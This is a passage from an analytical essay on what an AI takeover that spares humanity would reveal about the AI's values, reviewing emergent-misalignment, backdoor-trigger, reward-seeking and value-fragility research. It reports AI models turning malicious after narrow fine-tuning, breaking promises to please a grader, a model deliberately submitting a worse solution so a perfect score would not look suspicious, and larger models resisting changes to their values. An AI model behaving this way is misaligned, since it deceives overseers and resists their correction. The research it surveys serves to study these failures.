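Alfour (2023) says in *For Civilization and Against Niceness* that breaking the norms of civilisation and being mean often go together but are different. The same is true of an AI's conduct and its goals. Carlsmith describes paperclip-lovers who have perfect manners but almost worthless ends, and an all-powerful utilitarian who kills everyone but has ends that some people would call ideal. Since good conduct and good ends can exist separately, cooperative conduct is evidence of good ends only if something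 in training tends to produce both. Davidson similarly distinguishes an AI's cooperative drives from its long-term goals.

The paperclip example may make this sound worse than it is. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett thinks the paperclip maximiser is a misleading stereotype that does much to persuade people that a universe under unaligned AI would be nearly worthless. One of Carlsmith's readers similarly expected to find some beauty in whatever an alien mind loved, as people can admire a stamp collection without wanting one. If so, the galaxies might have some value under an AI that respects boundaries, but they would have as much under a ruthless AI with the same tastes. Christiano doubts that value would arise by accident. If an AI wants certain objects that happen to be conscious, he expects little good to result unless someone is deliberately aiming for good experiences.

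Carlsmith reaches much the same conclusion about niceness. Agents could all respect each other's property and break no laws, and the future could still lose all love, joy and even consciousness. To prevent that, agents who care about such things need enough power to preserve them.

Respect for agents might still rule out some terrible uses of the galaxies. An AI that wanted enormous numbers of paperclips might build minds to run its factories, and those minds would then be existing agents with preferences of their own. Carlsmith stipulates that his paperclip-lovers never put suffering or slavery into their paperclip piles. If an AI's norm also protected the minds it created, survivors would have reason to expect less suffering across the universe, though no more joy. But the AI could satisfy the norm by building workers who wanted only to make paperclips. And if the norm covered only agents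 who existed before the takeover, the AI's treatment of people on Earth would not be evidence of how it would treat the workers.

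## What experiments on language models show about values that come together

An AI's treatment of people is evidence about its plans for the galaxies only if training tends to shape both together. Researchers can't test this on an AI that has taken over, but they can train a language model to have one new habit and see what else changes. If training shapes each value separately, little else should change.

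### A bad habit that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. These were 6,000 requests for Python code, answered with code that had security holes. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

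*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that nothing similar happened when the examples contained secure code, or insecure code presented as teaching material. So the flawed code alone didn't corrupt the model. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that slips flawed code to people who trust it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect well outside programming. They generated bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set separately. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while good advice on the same subjects did not. They tested the models with 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical. When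 a user asked for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank.

The examples might have contained hints of malice for the model to copy, so Wang and colleagues also tried *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. They gave higher scores for wrong answers to o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. It became misaligned too, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suspect that the model already had a general idea of bad character, which training only had to strengthen.

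### Characters learned from human writing

They looked for that idea with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. From its 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the bad fine-tuning, turned them up and down, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down suppressed the malice in the fine-tuned models.

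Their explanation is that a model's first training, on huge amounts of human writing, teaches it to imitate many kinds of character, some more likely than others to give bad advice. When fine-tuning rewards bad advice, it strengthens a character who would give it, along with that character's other traits.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models whose weights anyone can download. Turning up a single feature made a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared attention heads, the components that carry information between words, across separately fine-tuned models. Three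 of the five heads most associated with misalignment were in the same places in every model.

These results support the view that an AI's care for humans is evidence of broadly humanlike values. The common-cause argument depends on something in human data tying traits together, and a learned character would do that. If an AI spared people because it had taken on a decent character, we would expect some of that decency in its other projects.

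These values are linked fairly loosely, though. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code tended to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to give users more harmful advice. Turning up the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more crimes but not to make more factual errors. Models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive but scored zero on the main test of misalignment. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

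A model can also show a bundle of values only in some situations. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to write insecure code only after a specific trigger. The model became broadly misaligned when the trigger was present and behaved normally otherwise. Similarly, an AI might be considerate whenever it deals with humans but follow very different values when it designs factories.

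Values that come together can also be easy to reverse together. Wang and colleagues started with a model that had become malicious after training on insecure code. After they fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Using 120 examples of good health advice instead brought the figure down to 0.5%. So the model's good character returned broadly, even when the new examples came from another field, but a character that 120 examples can reverse is a weak basis for predicting what an AI will do over billions of years. Earlier training doesn't seem to do much to protect good character. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining had included different material about AI. All four became misaligned after narrow fine-tuning, including one that had seen extra text about well-behaved AIs.

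### Whether good traits spread as well

Most of this evidence concerns malicious AIs, and an AI that spares humanity presumably isn't malicious. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on good traits instead. They used 5% of its reinforcement learning for conversations that rewarded fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A comparison model received only standard training. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, with an average gain of about 9 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three losses.

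In a stricter version, Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded good traits only in conversations about health. The model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at programming. This is good evidence that training a model in one sort of kindness or honesty can improve it in others. The training was also close to what developers actually do.

But the same researchers found that one good trait only weakly predicts another across OpenAI's existing models, from o3 to GPT-5.5. They ranked the models on many alignment tests and compared the rankings. The average correlation was 0.107, on a scale where 0 means that two rankings are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. This is well above what chance would produce but still close to 0.

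Survivors of a takeover would be in the second situation. They would see one trait in an AI that somebody else had trained and have to guess the others, without being able to train kindness into an AI and watch what else changed. A correlation of about 0.1 should change their expectations only slightly. The true link may be stronger, since these models all came from one developer, and similar models leave little variation to measure. Some pairs of tests were also much more strongly correlated. The researchers' own score for good traits had a correlation of 0.84 with one test of deception, but only 0.25 with the other tests on average.

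Different convictions can also lead a model to treat people well. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, started with a version of the small model Mistral 7B that gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time. They fine-tuned copies of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 safe answers about a single topic, either harassment or illegal acts. The safe answers followed one of four ethical outlooks: judging actions by their consequences, a Kantian ethics of duty, an emphasis on virtues, or treating AIs as subordinate to humans. Every copy became much safer on other topics too. Even the worst copy's rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points.

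The researchers then tested the copies on 360 statements about ethics. Copies trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with utilitarian statements, and copies trained on Kantian answers agreed more with statements about duty, though none had been trained on such questions. The subordinate outlook carried over less clearly. The copies had therefore picked up a whole outlook from narrow training, which is more evidence that values come in bundles. But a utilitarian and a Kantian will both refuse to help someone harass a neighbour. If each had a universe to use, the utilitarian might fill it with as much happiness as possible, while the Kantian might leave most of it alone. Survivors therefore couldn't work out which of these outlooks an AI had just from knowing that it treated people well.

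### Concern for animals, humans and other AIs

Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tested more directly whether care for one group spreads to another. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on synthetic documents in which respected institutions treated animal welfare as part of good decision-making. The documents never mentioned humans. They trained a comparison model on documents about urban density. The model trained on the animal welfare documents showed significantly more compassion for humans than the comparison model, and still did after further training in following instructions.

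This is some of the best evidence against purely narrow care, because the concern extended beyond the creatures it started with. But the training did not significantly change the model's scores for power-seeking or for willingness to accept correction. More compassion without more restraint about power is roughly what one would expect from an AI that took over out of ambition and then spared everyone.

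The experiment was small, with one model and a 15-question test of compassion. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck. In a related experiment, the effect of the training wore off. The model trained on documents first scored 77% on a test of concern for animals, while one trained on questions and answers about animals scored 40%. After further training on 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction-following, both scored about 52%.

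Other work suggests that models may learn human concerns along with the human exceptions to them. *Speciesism in AI* (2025) tested whether 17 models could recognise discrimination against animals and whether they judged it to be wrong. On average, they recognised it 86% of the time, but even the model that condemned it most often did so only 53% of the time. The models objected to using animals for meat in 28% of cases and for fur in 49%, much like people who eat meat but disapprove of fur. An AI that learned its ethics this way might care about humans and still make convenient exceptions elsewhere.

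*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. It isn't clear whether a model that cares more about other AIs also tends to care more about people, or less.

### Consistent preferences with odd contents

Mazeika and colleagues reached that result by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They used 500 outcomes and 23 models, and each model could answer only "A" or "B". They then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, chosen so that the probability of a model preferring x to y came as close as possible to

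Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ turns the gap in utility into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model's answers were arbitrary, no set of utilities would predict them well.

The utilities predicted choices more accurately for more capable models. Inconsistent models sometimes prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed such a cycle. Larger models also had more similar preferences, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues think overlapping training data may be the cause, which would fit the idea that human writing shapes AIs' values.

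The values themselves were much less reassuring. GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. These preferences are hard to attribute to a single humane character, so they support the piecemeal view. Consistency doesn't count against that view either, because an AI with perfectly consistent values could still keep people alive without giving them a single star.

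The shape of these preferences is relevant too. To compare N lives from one country with N from another, the researchers fitted curves of the form

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

and these often fitted very well. On such a curve, saving a second person is worth as much as going from four billion survivors to eight billion. An AI that really valued lives that way might be satisfied with keeping a village.

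Reading GPT-4o's answers so literally probably goes too far. The model may deny that it values one country's people above another's if someone asks it outright. Mazeika and colleagues also posed open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and even the largest models chose the option they had rated highest only a little more than 60% of the time. Any of these measures could therefore be a poor guide to what a model would do with real power. People interpreting an AI's decision to spare them would at least be judging an actual choice.

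### Good conduct aimed at a grader

A model may also behave well because it expects a high score for doing so. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model a *reward-seeker* to the extent that its beliefs about its grader, the program that scores it, guide what it does. A reward-seeker and a model with good values act the same as long as the grader rewards good behaviour. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the model believed.

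The researchers took an early and a late version of o3, from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a programming task.

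| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version looked very honest or very dishonest depending on what it predicted would score well. Højmark and colleagues also tested the open model gpt-oss-120b. A copy that had learned to cheat for high scores shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed wishes by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. They also mention an incident from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos, in which the model obtained correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

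If an AI's kindness came from this source, it would be a means to a score, and we could infer nothing from it about the AI's other aims. But the finding may not apply to all models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect.

An AI that had been kind in training only to score well would have no reason to stay kind after a takeover, when humans could no longer grade it. If an AI spared people then, that would be better evidence that it cared about them than years of good behaviour in training. But an AI with a strong habit of looking for graders might suspect that somebody was still scoring it, as in the simulations that Matolcsi proposes. Such an AI would be unusually easy to persuade to spare people, whatever its own plans for the galaxies.

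### Which traits training favours

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies how models acquire traits that nobody rewards. It uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how selection changes a population. In the simplest case, where training strengthens each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(trait, reward) / average reward

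The covariance on the right is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more reward. If 40% of a model's answers are considerate, and these succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 50% of the time, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.024 and the average reward is 0.54, so one round of training raises the considerate share by about 4 percentage points. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward consideration itself. If considerate answers succeeded as often as the rest, their share would stay the same.

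The researchers tested this with a very simple artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Traits that went with good answers became more common and those that went with bad answers rarer, though the reward did not depend on these traits.

On this account, traits come together because they happen to earn rewards in the same setting. A model could become more considerate of people while training on conversations, then remain just as considerate while learning to write software for an automatic grader. This supports Davidson's worry that different stages of training shape different parts of an AI's character. It also fits Christiano's argument that training exerts little pressure to remove a trace of kindness, because a trait that doesn't affect rewards has no covariance with them.

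Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a broader framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* suggests that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, because working out what the grader rewards helps with nearly every task, while writing tidy code helps only with programming. In its toy mathematical model, even a very rare tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

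If that is right, an AI's interest in scores might be the most general part of its character, and its kindness might be limited to the settings where training had rewarded it. That would support the narrow explanations for sparing humanity. But developers can also reward good traits in varied settings. Jagadeesh and colleagues did this in a twentieth of the training and improved results on 44 tests. The same pressure towards general strategies could then favour general decency, provided that the graders could tell it from a good imitation.

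### From these models to one that has taken power

Most of these experiments gave a finished model a short burst of artificial training. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* cites a warning that such narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained more broadly. Many of the models were also small or are now old. GPT-4o and o3 are well behind the best current models, and models' preferences seem to become more consistent as they grow more capable, so values might be more closely linked in newer models.

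The models have also never had the chance to reconsider their values and change themselves to match. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy experiment that hints at what could happen if they did. Qwen3.5-2B, a very small model, scored its own answers to questions about itself and about moral dilemmas, and reinforcement learning then reinforced the answers it had scored highly. In half the runs, the model learned that it could use the scores to shape itself. All 60 runs started from the same model but produced somewhat different characters. One professed love for the universe, another became a party loyalist, and another just gave itself full marks.

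Small accidents early in the process made a lasting difference to a 2-billion-parameter model. Such a model hardly reflects in the way a superintelligence might, but a superintelligence that rewrote itself could face the same problem on a larger scale. It might keep its regard for people while its other values changed, or lose that regard and keep the rest. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, which could limit such drift. An AI like that might protect whatever values it had when it took over, including any odd exchange rates.

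A model that seized power would also be atypical. In the same study, more capable models generally had a stronger aversion to coercive power, meaning power that depends on physical force. An AI that took over by force would either have unusual preferences or act against the ones it expressed. Anyone interpreting its sparing of humanity would then have to rely on evidence from models that, on the whole, preferred not to take power by force.

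## How much partly humanlike values would be worth across the universe

The most hopeful explanation for an AI sparing humanity after a takeover is that some of its terminal values overlap with human ones, and that the same values guide what it builds in the galaxies. Even if the survivors could confirm this, the universe might still turn out to be worth very little. Estimates range from almost nothing to about as much as humans would have achieved themselves, partly because people mean different things by 100% value.

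### A scale for futures

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025) gives the most exact scale, in an essay written with Fin Moorhouse. Extinction without a worthwhile successor scores 0, and the best future humanity could feasibly reach, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go, scores 1. Every other future is scored by comparing it with a gamble between those two. For example, a future scores 0.3 if having it for certain is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best future and a 70% chance of extinction.

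A delightful future can score badly. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people living in the solar system. If value is scope-sensitive, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would score only one in 20 billion, because it would leave the other reachable galaxies unused. A commenter in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such low-scoring futures as barren. They would contain real joy, possibly far more than in all of history so far.

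The series treats both extinction and a misaligned AI takeover as worth roughly zero. But its arguments about how humans could waste the universe apply just as well to an AI with some human values.

### Why one missing value could ruin the rest

The worry about an AI that has every human value except novelty goes back to a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky, which claimed that value is fragile. According to Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), his example was an AI with no sense of boredom.

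MacAskill and Moorhouse have a simple model of how such a gap could ruin a future. They treat the value of the future as a product of separate factors, each between 0 and 1:

V = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

One of their examples has six factors, five of which are at least 0.87, while the sixth is 0.03. The factors average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021. If five factors each vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average product is 1/2⁵, or about 3%, and three-quarters of such futures fall below 3.4%.

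The factors could be moral questions that people have barely begun to settle. The two list more than a dozen, such as how many minds to create, what makes a life go well, whether digital minds may be owned, and how much variety matters. An AI that sincerely wanted happy minds might work out the happiest possible life and run identical copies of it everywhere. That would lose almost all the possible value if variety matters a lot, but if only happiness matters, giving up some happiness for variety would be wasteful.

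They also think that well-meant uses of a galaxy would usually fall far short of the best use. If value is scope-sensitive, some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. They suspect the arrangement is worth many times more than nearly any alternative. One survey of human experience faintly supports this. Over half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. So an AI with only a rough idea of happiness might fill the universe with mild contentment and achieve almost none of the possible value.

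Agreement about ordinary matters wouldn't rule this out. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that people with very different philosophies all want health and wealth, because these help with almost any aim. They would stop agreeing once technology could deliver exactly what each of them ultimately values. Someone who maximised pleasure might design minds in featureless bliss with hardly any preferences, while someone who maximised satisfied preferences would design something very different. An AI could likewise agree with people on every present-day issue and still fill galaxies with things they would find worthless.

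Humans would face the same problem if they stayed in charge. MacAskill once thought that a future in which humanity survives would achieve less than 1% of its potential on average. He later raised this to about 10%, then settled on 5 to 10%. Even an AI with fully human values might therefore do rather badly on this scale.

### Soares's seven outcomes

Soares expects a misaligned AI to do much worse than humans. In 2022 he defined seven categories of possible futures, with help from his colleague Rob Bensinger, and gave rough odds for several scenarios. In the scenario below, humans never build superintelligence, and no aliens or alien-built AIs take the galaxies from them.

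| Outcome | What it means | Chance for humans without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the potential value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as splendid human civilisations everywhere | 68% |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling the universe with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | No worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience | 7% |
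| Unconscious meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

He thinks strong utopia is practically certain if humans build a superintelligence and fully succeed in aiming it at what they would ideally want. He expects a misaligned one to produce the fifth outcome by default, "a wasteland of molecular squiggles". He expects a better outcome from a randomly chosen alien species, because evolution shaped it too. Its ancestors probably had to live in groups and pass on their traits through a limited set of genes, whereas developers select AIs for being good at tasks. He therefore finds a large overlap with human values plausible for aliens but not for misaligned AIs.

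So he is pessimistic about misaligned AI mostly because he expects its values not to overlap with ours at all, and survivors who knew that the AI's values were partly humanlike would know he was wrong about that. He does think some overlap could be worth a great deal. He suspects he would choose "a smidge of poorly-implemented fun" over an alien queen's will carried out very competently. But the humans in that comparison have all the human values and lack the intelligence to act on them well. His odds don't cover a partly humanlike AI, which would have plenty of intelligence but only some of those values.

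### Whether small errors are ruinous

Grace, who works at the research group AI Impacts, thinks the fragility argument shows less than people suppose. It shows that value does not survive when one of its parts drops to zero, but it shows little about what happens when every part is slightly off. She thinks slight errors are more likely in an AI that learned from a lot of data. She compares this to drawing faces. A child drawing from memory may forget the nose, and the result hardly looks like a face, but image generators trained on photographs almost never make that mistake. Similarly, someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, and in 2009 writing values down may have seemed closer to the plan for giving them to an AI.

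The table shows how much value remains under the product model if an AI gets every factor slightly wrong.

| Score on each factor | 5 factors | 20 factors | 100 factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |

If the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, Grace is right even if the AI only roughly satisfies each one. But with a hundred factors, an AI that scores 95% on each would achieve less than 1% of the possible value. Nobody knows how many factors there are, or whether they should be multiplied.

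She also argues that there is no single set of human values. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, in expectation, than putting some other human in charge. She concedes that such an AI could still be a huge loss for someone whose own values would produce a vastly better future than other people's.

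A commenter on Barnett's 2024 essay used a toy model to argue that the loss from AI control would be much larger. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with human moral concepts. Humans hold a thousand of them and give each an equal share of the future, so any one person's values get a thousandth. Now suppose an AI holds S sets drawn at random from the million. The chance that it holds this person's values is S/1,000,000, and if it does, they get a share of 1/S. The expected share is

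S/1,000,000 × 1/S = 1/1,000,000

which is a thousand times less than under human control. Barnett replied that future generations of humans will have different values too, and that utilitarianism barely existed 500 years ago. The commenter agreed that this was a worry but expected to have more in common with future humans than with an unaligned AI.

If the AI in this model took half its sets of values from the thousand that humans hold and drew the other half at random, the person's expected share would be about 1 in 2,000, half of what it would be if the AI took all its sets from humans. The value falls only by half because each set gets its own territory, and nothing in one territory spoils another. In the product model, by contrast, an AI that met half the requirements and ignored the rest would achieve almost nothing. The worth of partly humanlike values therefore depends heavily on whether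 the AI would pursue them in separate places or mix them with its other aims in everything it built.

Grace's comparison with faces is weak here because an image generator produces typical faces, while an AI with scope-sensitive values would look for whatever satisfied those values most, and small errors in its values matter more at the extremes. She also makes an exception for an AI that only pretended to share its makers' values during training, since its real values could be almost anything. An AI that took power against its makers' wishes is more likely than most to have pretended in this way.

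### Whether odd goals could still be worth something

Barnett doubts that the AI's goals need to be very humanlike. He asks why wanting a paperclip should be much less worthy than wanting a luxury watch. In either case, getting the object could satisfy a mind that matters morally. A civilisation of conscious paperclip makers who enjoyed their work might then be worth a lot to a utilitarian, even if nobody else wanted the paperclips.

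This requires the AI, or the minds it creates, to be conscious, unless satisfying preferences matters even without consciousness. Barnett thinks consciousness probably arises naturally in sophisticated minds. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 500 million years ago. Many theories of consciousness also describe ways of processing information that an AI could share.

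Soares thinks human consciousness was more of an accident. He is 90% confident that if someone built hundreds of unrelated superintelligences at random, fewer than 1% would be conscious. To show that an optimiser needn't feel anything, he imagines a time machine that tries random actions and resets the universe until the universe is full of paperclips. The machine would get past every obstacle without thinking. This example is a good answer to anyone who thinks powerful optimisation must involve experience, but it gives less reason to think that AIs trained on human writing would lack experience, since they work nothing like the time machine.

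Barnett also thinks people overrate human control. Few humans are total utilitarians, and most of the conscious creatures people deliberately bring into existence are animals they want to eat. If humans kept power, he expects they would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. An unaligned AI that had learned human moral concepts could easily be more utilitarian than humans are. He therefore considers it unclear, from a total utilitarian's point of view, whether alignment improves the long-run future at all.

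Greenblatt objects that Barnett is wrong about where most of the value would come from. He thinks that minds designed to have good lives could contain far more value per unit of computing power than minds that happen to be content while doing something else. If the difference is a factor of a thousand, an AI that spent 1% of its resources on the first kind and 99% on the second would create about ten times as much value with the 1%.

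Barnett replied that an AI might deliberately maximise its own happiness, and that its happiness would count just as much if the motive were selfish. Greenblatt thinks selfish minds would have little reason to create many others, so relatively few minds would exist to be happy. He also expects current training methods to produce AIs that care about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences.

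If Greenblatt is right, a small amount of the right humanlike value could matter more than a broad resemblance to humans. An AI that enjoyed human jokes, music and company might add little, while one that used a hundredth of the galaxies to create good lives for their own sake might account for most of the expected value of a takeover.

### What the percentages measure

Greenblatt and Barnett have both put numbers on an AI-controlled universe. Their numbers look similar, but they measure different things.

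| Who | What they are scoring | What counts as 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | AIs that take over | Human control | 10–30% |
| Greenblatt | Aliens | Human control | 50–90% |
| Greenblatt | AI control, leaving out trade | His own control | About 11% |
| Greenblatt | Human control, leaving out trade | His own control | About 67% |
| Barnett | Unaligned AI built now | Aligned AI built now | 15% |
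| Barnett | Unaligned AI built in 100 years | Aligned AI built now | 25% |
| Barnett | Aligned AI built in 100 years | Aligned AI built now | 50% |
| MacAskill | Humanity surviving and keeping control | The best feasible future | 5–10% |

Greenblatt's 11% comes from a separate discussion, in which he guessed that AI control would be worth a ninth as much as a universe run on his own values after reflection. He thought general human control would be worth about two-thirds as much as that universe, so AI control would be worth about 17% as much as human control (1/9 ÷ 2/3), which is well within his other range. He calls these numbers incredibly uncertain.

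Barnett's 15% reflects more than what the AI would do with the galaxies. He says he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people, relationships and values that exist today, much of which will be gone in a century. That is why he halves the value of an aligned AI that arrives a hundred years late. Some of the 85% he subtracts for an unaligned AI may therefore be for harm to people now alive. If the AI spared them and treated them well, he might subtract less, even if it acted the same way elsewhere.

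Greenblatt is much more optimistic about humans than MacAskill is, so it would be a mistake to multiply their ranges and conclude that an AI would achieve 0.5 to 3% of what is possible. Greenblatt expects that more than half of the intergalactic resources under human control would probably go to whatever people endorsed after careful, fairly altruistic reflection. Someone who shared MacAskill's doubts about humans might think an AI could match humans more easily, because the standard would be lower.

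Barnett finds it bizarre that Greenblatt rates aliens so far above AIs. Developers train AIs on human data and try to align them, while aliens would resemble humans only by coincidence. He thinks Greenblatt's view is a bit like preferring aliens to genetically engineered human descendants. Greenblatt replies that he is judging only the AIs that succeed in taking over. Their developers evidently failed to give them values that would have stopped them from seizing power, so something else may have gone wrong as well.

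Greenblatt's score is also an average over very different futures. He thinks an AI's own aims would most likely produce almost nothing of value, but might produce something valuable. An average of 20% might come from a one in three chance of a score of 60% and a two in three chance of zero. If so, 20% would be much too low for an AI already known to have partly humanlike values that guided its large projects. A participant in another discussion similarly suggested that an AI with strong but only partly utilitarian values might be just a few times less valuable to a utilitarian than a fully utilitarian one.

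The value assigned to misaligned AI control also depends on which outcome counts as zero. Greenblatt thinks such control is considerably better than nobody ever using the galaxies, but probably somewhat worse than Earth never producing a spacefaring civilisation. In the second case, aliens might eventually reach some of the same galaxies and use them better. If aliens reached 40% of the galaxies and their use of each was worth 70% as much as humans', they would produce 28% of the value humans would have produced with all of them. An AI that controlled all the galaxies but used them only 20% as well as humans would produce 20%.

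### When partial likeness is worse than none

All these scores are positive, but an AI that shared some human values could produce a universe worse than an empty one. Brian Tomasik, who writes about preventing suffering, calls such cases *near misses*. An AI that values only paperclips has little reason to create anything that can suffer, apart perhaps from its workers, but one that values minds may create trillions of them, so any mistake about how they should live could cause vast suffering.

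The AI might value conscious beings without caring how they feel. It might have learned from human writing that hardship gives life meaning, and so impose far too much of it. Or it might have learned to love wilderness. Barnett notes that most people would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals in them. An AI with that preference might leave Earth's forests standing, then cover a billion planets with ecosystems in which most animals starved or were eaten soon after birth. In the worst case, an error could reverse one of the AI's values, so that it understood suffering very well and tried to produce it.

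Soares makes the related point that aliens might create worse worlds than AIs would, because they share more with humans and so are more likely to affect the things humans care about, for better or worse. He guesses that the overlap helps on balance. In every scenario, he gives the very worst outcomes a probability of less than half a per cent.

Whether the risk outweighs the benefit depends on how common near misses are and how bad they would be. Let an indifferent AI be worth 0, a partly humanlike AI that avoids such mistakes be worth 1, and a near miss be worth −k. If a fraction m of partly humanlike AIs are near misses, they are better than indifferent ones on average when

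(1 − m) − m × k > 0, or m < 1 / (1 + k)

| How bad a near miss is, relative to a success | Share of near misses that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|
| A tenth as bad as a success is good | 91% |
| Equally bad | 50% |
| 5 times as bad | 17% |
| 50 times as bad | 2% |

Greenblatt guesses that the worst possible use of computing power might be five times as bad as the best use is good. MacAskill, allowing for uncertainty about ethics, would give bad things such as suffering roughly four to ten times the weight of good ones. The last row also assumes that value is fragile. If an AI that avoids near misses still achieves only a tenth of the best possible value, and the worst near miss is five times as bad as the best outcome is good, then that near miss is 50 times as bad as what the AI achieves is good.

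Greenblatt doubts that near misses would come close to the worst case. He sees no strong reason to expect extreme harm, and he thinks that, per unit of computing power, the suffering an AI causes incidentally would be much less bad than optimised good would be good. If it were a thousandth as intense, an AI that spent 5% of its resources on optimised good and caused incidental suffering with the other 95% would offset only about 2% of the value it created.

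This is a good reply to worries about miserable factory workers. It's weaker against Tomasik's argument, because in a near miss the AI creates the minds on purpose rather than as by-products, and may devote most of its resources to them. Still, an AI aiming at wilderness or meaningful hardship would be unlikely to create the most painful minds possible, for the same reason that an AI with a rough idea of happiness would be unlikely to create the best ones. It would aim for the most painful minds only if one of its values were reversed.

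The other participant in that exchange, who thought AI control had negative expected value, gave some weight to ethical views that put preventing suffering first. On such views, near misses can matter even if they are rare and fairly mild. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a less extreme view with a similar result. Good things add less and less value as they accumulate, up to a limit of 1, and a common-sense utopia around a single star is already worth 0.5. Bad things are counted separately, and one star system full of them subtracts 0.5. Suppose an AI fills all but one of the 10²² reachable star systems with wonderful lives, and the remaining one with bad things. The good can't exceed 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so this future scores at most 0.5. The future would score at least as high if an indifferent AI let people build their utopia around the Sun and turned everything else into paperclips.

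## How far sparing should change what we expect

The benefit of an AI having partly humanlike values matters to survivors only in proportion to the chance that their AI has them. The takeover is the first evidence about that chance, so survivors have to account for it before they can learn anything from being spared.

### What the takeover already shows

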